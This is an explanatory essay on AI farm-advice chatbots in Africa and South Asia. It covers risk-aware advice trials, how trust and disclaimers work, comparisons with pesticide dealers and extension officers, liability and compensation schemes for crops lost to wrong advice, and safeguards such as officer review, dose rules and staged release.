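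Farmers in every group can use a chatbot on Telegram, in the local language or English. In the control group, it recommends the type, amount and timing of fertiliser, and gives rainfall forecasts and a single estimate of the return on the investment. In the risk-aware group, the chatbot adds that yields and prices vary, describes returns under several scenarios and adjusts its guidance on profit for risk. A third group gets the risk-aware chatbot and a short video that explains risk and shows that the chatbot can answer questions about chances. The fourth gets the risk-aware chatbot and an investment game, in which farmers choose how much to spend on fertiliser, see what they would have earned, and get a nudge to ask the chatbot how likely different returns are.

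| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Risk-aware chatbot against fixed advice | Whether information about risk changes decisions or returns |
| Video against risk-aware chatbot alone | Whether an explanation helps farmers use that information |
| Game against risk-aware chatbot alone | Whether practice and a nudge to ask about chances help |
| Game against video | Whether practice helps more than a similar amount of explanation |

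The risk-aware chatbot gives the recommendation as well as the risks, so the trial compares an instruction alone with an instruction plus probabilities, and no group gets only the probabilities. The trial also can't show whether having a chatbot is worthwhile, because every group has one.

The main outcomes are fertiliser spending and management, yields, profit margins, and farmers' trust, satisfaction and sense of control. The trial runs until the end of 2027 and has no results yet. Under the assumptions used for the Kenyan FarmerChat trial, a comparison between two groups could reliably detect only yield differences of about 16 percent or more. The trial is more likely to give clear results on spending and understanding.

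Those answers will need careful reading, because neither lower nor higher spending on fertiliser shows by itself whether the advice helped. A farmer who learns that fertiliser loses money in one year out of four may buy less of it. Her average income would fall, but she could still be better off if a loss would have left her without seed for the next season.

CIMMYT researchers are also interested in risk because African farmers often give up seemingly profitable fertiliser after a disappointing first harvest. It is unclear whether hearing about the uncertainty beforehand makes the disappointment easier to bear, but the Karnataka results suggest it may help only a little.

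### What a trust score measures

Farmers can also rely on a service too much. In the Kenyan survey that found nearly unanimous trust in FarmerChat, 83 percent of users were using this kind of service for the first time, according to 60 Decibels. Women trusted it more than men did, and 51 percent of women said it met all their farming needs, compared with 37 percent of men. Only 10 percent of users reported a problem, mostly slow performance, updates or trouble with image recognition.

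Anyone can see that software is slow, but users usually can't tell that a dose is wrong. Suppose they recognise one wrong answer in ten. They will notice errors in 0.5 percent of answers from a chatbot that is wrong 5 percent of the time, and in 2 percent of answers from one that is wrong 20 percent of the time. The second chatbot makes four times as many mistakes, but if satisfaction is measured as the share of answers in which users notice no error, it falls only from 99.5 to 98 percent.

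Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports early results from user tests in India and Kenya, which show that trust in FarmerChat rises significantly when its advice agrees with farmers' own experience and with what other advisers have told them. This is a reasonable way to check an unfamiliar source, but it leads farmers to trust a chatbot more when it repeats a common mistake than when it corrects one.

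In the same tests, voice mattered most to farmers with less education. But a listener can't glance back at a percentage or a dose, and she misses a notice printed at the top of the screen unless somebody reads it out.

Researchers could measure trust better by recording how often farmers follow the chatbot's right answers (the hit rate) and how often they follow its wrong ones (the false-alarm rate). Farmers' trust is well placed only if the first rate is much higher than the second. 60 Decibels has already compared what farmers did with what the chatbot told them. If an agronomist marked each answer as right or wrong, those records would give both rates.

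### Whether warnings change behaviour

A disclaimer such as "AI-generated content may contain errors" may help a provider in court, but its effect on users is much less certain. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of AI disclaimers, describes two ways a disclaimer can fail. People who see the same line on every answer may stop noticing it, as Mr Wu never noticed his. Others may read it as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

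*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews experiments on what makes people hold back from following AI advice. In one, Bo, Wan and Anderson gave people a language model's advice on law-school admission puzzles and estimation problems, and tried adding a disclaimer, highlighting doubtful passages, and leaving the answer implicit. These measures made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but people also turned down more of the good advice, so in general they didn't get better at telling which advice to accept.

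Having something to lose doesn't fully restore caution either. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could see AI advice almost stopped admitting that they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them rely on the AI less and answer more questions correctly, but it did not restore their willingness to say they didn't know. A farmer has far more at stake than a quiz payment, so he may be more careful than they were, but Mr Wu had a whole field at stake and followed the plan.

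Putting the same warning on every answer can even do harm. Suppose, as before, that a farmer gains 10 dollars by following a right answer and loses 100 by following a wrong one. Suppose also that nine answers in ten are on safe topics and are right 95 percent of the time, while the tenth is about herbicides and is right only 80 percent of the time. Farmers follow 90 percent of answers without a warning and 60 percent of those with one.

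| Where the warning appears | Average gain per answer |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | $2.57 |
| On every answer | $1.71 |
| Only on herbicide answers | $2.93 |

Putting the warning on every answer is the worst of the three options because it scares people away from a lot of good advice. Putting it only on the herbicide answers works best, and would probably work even better in practice, since people are more likely to notice a warning they seldom see. But even with the warning, the herbicide answers lose the farmer money on average, so the chatbot would do better to withhold them.

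Mr Wu said that one word of caution alongside the plan would have stopped him. People are often wrong about what would have changed their minds, but a developer could test his claim with a simple experiment. It would show farmers spraying plans with a general warning, a specific one ("this can kill sesame") or none, and record which plans they said they would use. Including some safe plans would show whether the specific warning deters farmers only from the dangerous ones.

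## What does the advice replace, and who can bear its errors?

If a chatbot withholds an answer about herbicide, a farmer may guess, ask the dealer who sells the chemicals, wait for an extension officer or ask a general chatbot. Whether withholding the answer protects her depends on how good those alternatives are.

Suppose a disease will destroy 100 dollars' worth of a farmer's crop unless she treats it correctly, and any spray costs 10 dollars. A farm chatbot recommends the right treatment half the time, and one time in a hundred it recommends a product that kills another 100 dollars' worth of crop. Following its advice leaves her 39 dollars better off on average than not treating (50 − 10 − 1). These figures are invented, as are those for the alternatives below.

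| What she would do otherwise | Assumption | Average gain | Chatbot better by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | Right 20% of the time | $10 | $29 |
| Wait for an officer, and guess if nobody comes | Officer comes in time for one farmer in ten | $17 | $22 |
| Ask a dealer | Right 40% of the time, sells $5 of needless chemicals | $25 | $14 |
| Ask a general chatbot | Right 45% of the time, kills the crop 3% of the time | $32 | $7 |
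| See an officer in time | Right 90% of the time | $80 | −$41 |

The last row matters if a government treats the chatbot as a reason to employ fewer officers. Farmers who see an officer when one comes and use the chatbot otherwise gain $43.10 on average. Without officers, the average gain drops by only $4.10, but the one farmer in ten whom an officer used to reach is $41 worse off.

### How good are dealers and officers?

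Many farmers get most of their pesticide advice from the shop that sells the product. Struelens, Rivera and colleagues (2022), in *Pesticide misuse among small Andean farmers stems from pervasive misinformation by retailers*, sent farmers and agronomy students to 1,489 retailers in Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru. Each visitor showed a photo of a common local pest, described an invented field and asked what to buy and how to use it. Only 11.8 percent of the recommendations were correct from diagnosis to dose. About 23 percent of the retailers misidentified the pest, 49 percent proposed the wrong product and 52 percent gave the wrong dose.

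The researchers checked the advice against manufacturers' datasheets, so a product that would have worked could still count as wrong. The visitors also reported the advice from memory. But the failures are too common for these problems to explain most of them.

A similar experiment in China suggests that some bad advice is deliberate, or at least convenient. In *Savior or Driver?*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2024) sent trained customers to 194 pesticide shops with a photo of aphid-infested lettuce. When the customer relied on the shopkeeper, 79.8 percent of shopkeepers recommended more than the label's maximum dose, compared with 51.6 percent when the shopkeeper learned that the customer would read the label.

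These figures are not directly comparable with the KrishokChat tests, where the best model gave the right treatment from memory 44 percent of the time. The models answered clear written questions about Bangladeshi crops, while the Andean retailers had to recognise a pest from a photo. A fair test would give models and retailers the same photos and the same farmer's account of the problem.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is about diagnosis. In *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*, Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2020) tested how well a phone app, extension officers and farmers in East Africa recognised two virus diseases and mite damage in cassava. The app was right 65 percent of the time, officers 40 to 58 percent and farmers 18 to 31 percent. In the field, the app's accuracy rose to between 74 and 88 percent when it examined six leaves per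 plant.

People taking the test had 15 seconds to judge each projected photograph. An officer in a field can look at more of the plant and ask where the cuttings came from, so the test probably understates what officers can do. Some of the researchers belonged to organisations that had developed the app. Still, the result is six years old and image recognition has improved since, so a current app would probably beat most officers at this task. The study didn't test choosing a treatment, which is a different task.

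The main weakness of extension officers is that there are too few of them. According to the World Bank, India has about one extension worker for every 5,000 farmers, while national guidelines call for one for every 1,100 or fewer. In Nigeria, one officer may serve 10,000. The International Food Policy Research Institute's *Grounding AI in practice* points out that farmers can question an officer and raise concerns afterwards, a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure. It adds that farmers in WhatsApp and Facebook groups check advice with one another, which doesn't happen in a private exchange with a chatbot.

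General chatbots are a poor but rapidly improving substitute for local advice. *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?* (Koo, 2023) describes an early test of ChatGPT on weed control for Nigerian cassava growers. The answers were not inaccurate, but they ignored the crop's growth stage or recommended products that a smallholder might not be able to afford.

In a test from Ghana, *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares a small OpenAI model working alone with the same model inside a system that looks up approved products and audits each draft. Across 1,240 simulated pest reports, an AI judge found that the model's answers met every safety rule, such as using only registered pesticides, 62 percent of the time alone and 94 percent of the time inside the system. If farmers will ask a general chatbot anyway, this gap is the benefit of offering them the purpose-built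 system instead.

### The case for releasing a service with known errors

Waiting for proof can cost farmers money. The Kenyan FarmerChat trial, for example, takes 19 months. Suppose a provider withholds a chatbot from a million farmers for that long, and the chatbot would have earned each of them 4.50 dollars a year, the lower estimate for Odisha's voice service. The farmers would forgo about 7.1 million dollars. If the chatbot would also have destroyed a 500-dollar crop for one user in a thousand each year, early release would have cost them about 0.8 million dollars. On average, farmers do better with early release unless the chatbot destroys such a crop for more than nine users in a thousand each year.

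This argument is strongest for people with no adviser, but they may not be the first to benefit. Collis and colleagues report that 30 percent of the farmers surveyed about five AI services in Kenya and Bihar had a university, polytechnic or similar qualification. Half of those who had not acted on the advice said they lacked the money or couldn't get the inputs. Advice alone does little for these farmers, so they don't lose much if it is delayed.

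The 4.50 dollars also comes from a service whose messages agronomists wrote, and no chatbot trial has yet reported a gain. Even if the estimate is right, about 1,600 households lose a season's crop so that the rest gain about 7 dollars each. The argument doesn't require releasing everything at once, either. A provider can answer questions about compost now and withhold advice on herbicides until it has better evidence.

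### One mistake repeated across a district

The sum above assumes that the ruined households are scattered. They might all live in the same place.

Suppose 5,000 farm households in a district use the same chatbot, and each normally eats half its maize harvest and sells the rest. Each household has a 1 percent chance a year of losing its harvest to a wrong answer. If the errors are independent, about 50 households lose their harvest every year. If the chatbot gives every user the same wrong answer, all 5,000 lose their harvest in about one year out of 100, and none do in the other years. Both patterns destroy about 5,000 harvests a century on average.

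In the bad year the district grows only as much maize as it eats. Suppose this raises the price by half, and every household has borrowed 100 dollars for seed.

| | Independent errors, every year | Shared error, one year in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Households that lose their harvest | 50 | 5,000 |
| Price of a sack | $20 | $30 |
| Cost of food for a household with no harvest | $200 | $300 |
| Cost to each unharmed household of feeding the others | $1 | $300 |
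| Seed loans that go unpaid | $5,000 | $500,000 |

When errors are scattered, neighbours can feed the victims for a dollar each, and a lender can cover the bad loans by charging slightly higher interest. With a shared error, each unharmed household would have to support a ruined one. A lender with 100,000 dollars in reserve would fail, and then nobody in the district could borrow for seed, including people who never used the chatbot. Each ruined household also loses 500 dollars instead of 400, because it has to buy food when food is expensive. Households that kept their maize can sell it for an extra 100 dollars, if they don't give it away.

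The price effect depends on the crop. One district's sesame is a small part of national supply, so losing it would barely move the price. Even correct advice can lose its value when many people receive it. If a chatbot tells 5,000 households that this is a good week to sell, the price may fall before most of them reach the market.

Human advisers share errors too. In the Andean study, 79 percent of the products that retailers recommended attacked pests in one of only six ways, which makes pests more likely to become resistant. Still, a retailer's mistaken dose affects only that shop's customers.

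How widely a chatbot repeats an error depends partly on its design. The Ghanaian system, Pezego, stores advice that officers have approved and reuses it when a new report closely matches an earlier one on crop, pest, growth stage and place. In the simulation it did so for 59.6 percent of reports. Reuse cuts waiting times and keeps the model from inventing a new dose, but if an officer approves a wrong dose, the system repeats it to every later farmer whose report matches.

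A shared error is at least easier to find and fix. Thousands of fields dying in one week would cause alarm, while 50 scattered failures could pass for bad luck. One correction would then protect all later users. This helps when the damage shows quickly, as with a herbicide that kills the crop overnight, but a wrong sowing date may stay hidden until harvest, after every user has followed it.

### Does the threat of paying make advice safer?

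Supporters of liability expect providers to take more care if they must pay for dead crops, while opponents expect liability to make free services close. No study has tested either claim on farm chatbots, but evidence from other fields is relevant to both.

The Chinese pesticide shops show that advisers behave better when somebody can check their advice. The share of shopkeepers who recommended too much pesticide fell by 28 percentage points because a customer might read a label, without any threat of a lawsuit. More than half still exceeded the maximum. The effect may carry over only partly to chatbots, because a shopkeeper earns more from a larger dose and the operator of an independent chatbot doesn't. A chatbot run by a pesticide company would be a closer match.

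Some evidence from medicine favors less liability. In *Defensive Medicine*, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied the US military health system, where active-duty patients treated at military hospitals can't sue for careless treatment but their family members can. They found suggestive evidence that this immunity from lawsuits cut spending on hospital care by 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. So some of the care doctors give under threat of a lawsuit seems to protect them more than their patients. But doctors also answer to licensing boards and to colleagues who see their work. A chatbot's developer may face neither, so removing its liability could do more damage.

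Liability can shrink supply, as it did with vaccines. In the 1980s, lawsuits over a childhood whooping cough vaccine led several American manufacturers to stop making it, although its benefits far outweighed its harms. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund that compensates injured people without proof of fault. Unlike vaccine makers, a company offering a free chatbot has no price it can raise to cover liability.

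Indian seed sellers can also raise their prices. Farmers have won claims against them for years and can still buy seed, so liability doesn't always drive suppliers away. The court cases don't show whether the seed got better.

For a free service, the size of the compensation bill matters most. At the invented error rate of one ruined crop per thousand users, full compensation would cost 50 cents per user a year, more than the roughly 40 cents it costs to run FarmerChat. Checking risky answers would cost 5 cents each. If each farmer gets one risky answer every two years, and the checks catch four in five of the answers that would ruin a crop, the total cost of checks and compensation falls from 50 cents to 12.5.

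A liable provider therefore has good reason to pay for review, but refusing every question about pesticides would cost it even less. The farmer would then ask a general chatbot, whose developer is harder to sue. Liability is likely to make farmers safer only if it also applies to general chatbots that give the same advice. Otherwise it may penalise careful services and send their users to careless ones.

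### Four ways to cover a farmer's loss

Lawsuits are a slow way to compensate farmers for crops lost to bad advice. A provider could instead buy insurance, contribute to a public fund or promise to pay for losses itself, or the farmer's own crop insurance could cover losses from bad advice.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Provider guarantee | The provider, and through it donors or subscribers | Losses larger than the provider's money, and those the farmer can't trace to the advice |
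| Insurance of AI errors | The provider, through premiums | Losses the provider isn't liable for, and any above the policy's limit |
| Public compensation fund | Taxpayers, or providers through a levy | Kinds of harm that the fund's rules don't list |
| Crop insurance | Farmers and governments, through premiums | Usually a wrong spray or a poor selling price |

A guarantee works best for damage that is rare, sudden and easy to recognise. If a farmer sprays a recommended chemical and the crop dies, the provider has the conversation on record, a photo shows the damage, and an agronomist can confirm that the chemical kills that crop. The farmer doesn't have to prove that the provider was careless. A guarantee on forecasts would be far more expensive, because even good forecasts are often wrong. The forecasting method used for Telangana's farmers misses about one year in four. Paying every farmer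 $50 after a miss would cost about $13.50 per farmer per year, for a message that costs a few cents to send.

A small charity could not honor a guarantee or cover the losses from its savings after a shared error. In the district example, the provider would owe at least 2 million dollars in one season. Insurance spreads that risk, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling businesses cover against customer lawsuits over faulty AI tools, through insurers at Lloyd's of London. Such a policy pays only when the business is liable, so a farmer whose claim the law rejects gets nothing from it. Insurers also dislike risks that produce thousands of claims at once and may cap what they pay.

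A public fund can pay people for their losses without anyone proving fault. The American vaccine injury fund is financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. A levy of 10 cents on each FarmerChat answer would cover the losses if advice ruined one 500-dollar crop per thousand users, since users have averaged five answers each. The fund would have to decide which losses count. It could list them, as the vaccine programme lists injuries it presumes a vaccine caused, starting with crops killed by a recommended chemical. Losses from sowing late on a bad forecast would be much harder to include, since nobody can tell which farmers would have waited anyway.

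Crop insurance already covers many farmers, but it can leave out the person whom bad advice harms most. India's public scheme pays mainly according to the average yield of a village or group of villages. If a wrong answer ruined crops across a whole area, the average could fall enough to trigger a payment, unless the insurer treated the mistake as preventable. A lone farmer like Mr Wu would get nothing, because his neighbours' healthy crops would keep the average up.

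A capped guarantee, backed by insurance or a fund for shared errors, is probably the best way to cover sudden, traceable damage. Crop insurance is better suited to bad seasons that a reasonable forecast failed to predict.

### Safeguards that stop errors or limit their spread

The simplest safeguard is to have a trained person read risky answers first. In Pezego, an AI model drafts the advice and a local extension officer can approve or change it. During training sessions, officers made substantive changes to 19 of 135 drafts, and 16 of those changes concerned the choice or dose of pesticide. Some of the 16 only added a local brand name or a dilution rate, so they were not corrections. Nobody checked the 116 drafts that officers accepted, so any mistakes in them were counted as correct.

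The officers in the project served an average of 1,481 farmers each. If each farmer asked five questions a season and each check took three minutes, an officer would need 370 hours a season to review every draft. An AI judge could sort the drafts first. When Li and colleagues tested one on the same 135 drafts, it flagged 16 of the 19 that officers had changed and two of the others. At that rate, reading only flagged drafts would cut the work to about 49 hours, but three of the 135 test drafts would have gone out without the changes they needed.

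Fixed rules can catch some errors before or after the model writes. *KrishokTech* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bengali advisory system that adds such rules to a chatbot. It sends requests about certain dangerous chemicals to a government call centre, asks which crop the farmer means, and stops to check if the photo and the question are about different crops. After the model drafts an answer, the system deletes any dose that the official guidance doesn't support. It caught 114 of 118 wrong doses that the researchers planted and left all 38 correct answers unchanged.

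Under the first rule, the system initially caught only one of 85 dangerous requests written as farmers might spell them, in informal Bengali or Latin letters. It caught all 85 once it translated them into standard terms. The researchers wrote the test requests themselves and have not measured what happens in farmers' fields.

A dose limit alone would not have saved Mr Wu's sesame, because the chemical itself was wrong for the crop. Preventing that error requires checking each chemical against the crop. KrishokTech comes close by showing the model only guidance that fits the farmer's crop, but it covers six crop groups and sesame isn't one of them. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that farm chatbots never recommend unclear mixtures of products or doses that the label doesn't allow. The ban on unclear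 mixtures might have stopped Mr Wu's plan, which combined four products, but the paper reports no test results for the proposal.

Some errors will get past every rule, so a provider should also limit how many people meet a new error first. It could release each version to a small group, phone the farmers whose crops failed, and pause the release as soon as it finds a crop that the advice killed. But a small group may not reveal rare errors.

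| True rate of crop-killing advice | Chance that 1,000 users see none | Chance that 5,000 users see none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 user in 1,000 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 user in 10,000 | 90% | 61% |

A group of 5,000 is almost always enough to detect the more dangerous service. The rule would also pause the safer one 39 percent of the time, which is acceptable if a pause means finding and fixing the fault instead of shutting down. To reduce the harm from shared errors, the provider could spread the first group across many districts and limit how many farmers receive the same new answer until the first ones report back.

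The last safeguard is to tell other providers what went wrong. Several chatbots may run on the same model or learn from the same web pages, so another service could repeat the advice that killed a farmer's crop. The public record of Mr Wu's case names neither the product nor the model, so other developers have little to test. A useful report would give the farmer's question, the answer, the model's version, the crop and the size of the loss.

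Providers have reason to keep such details quiet, since a farmer's lawyer could use them in a lawsuit. Aviation has partly solved this problem with a reporting scheme that NASA has run for American pilots and air-traffic controllers since 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. A farm version would also need to publish how many farmers had received similar advice, because ten dead fields among 200 is a far worse record than ten among two million.
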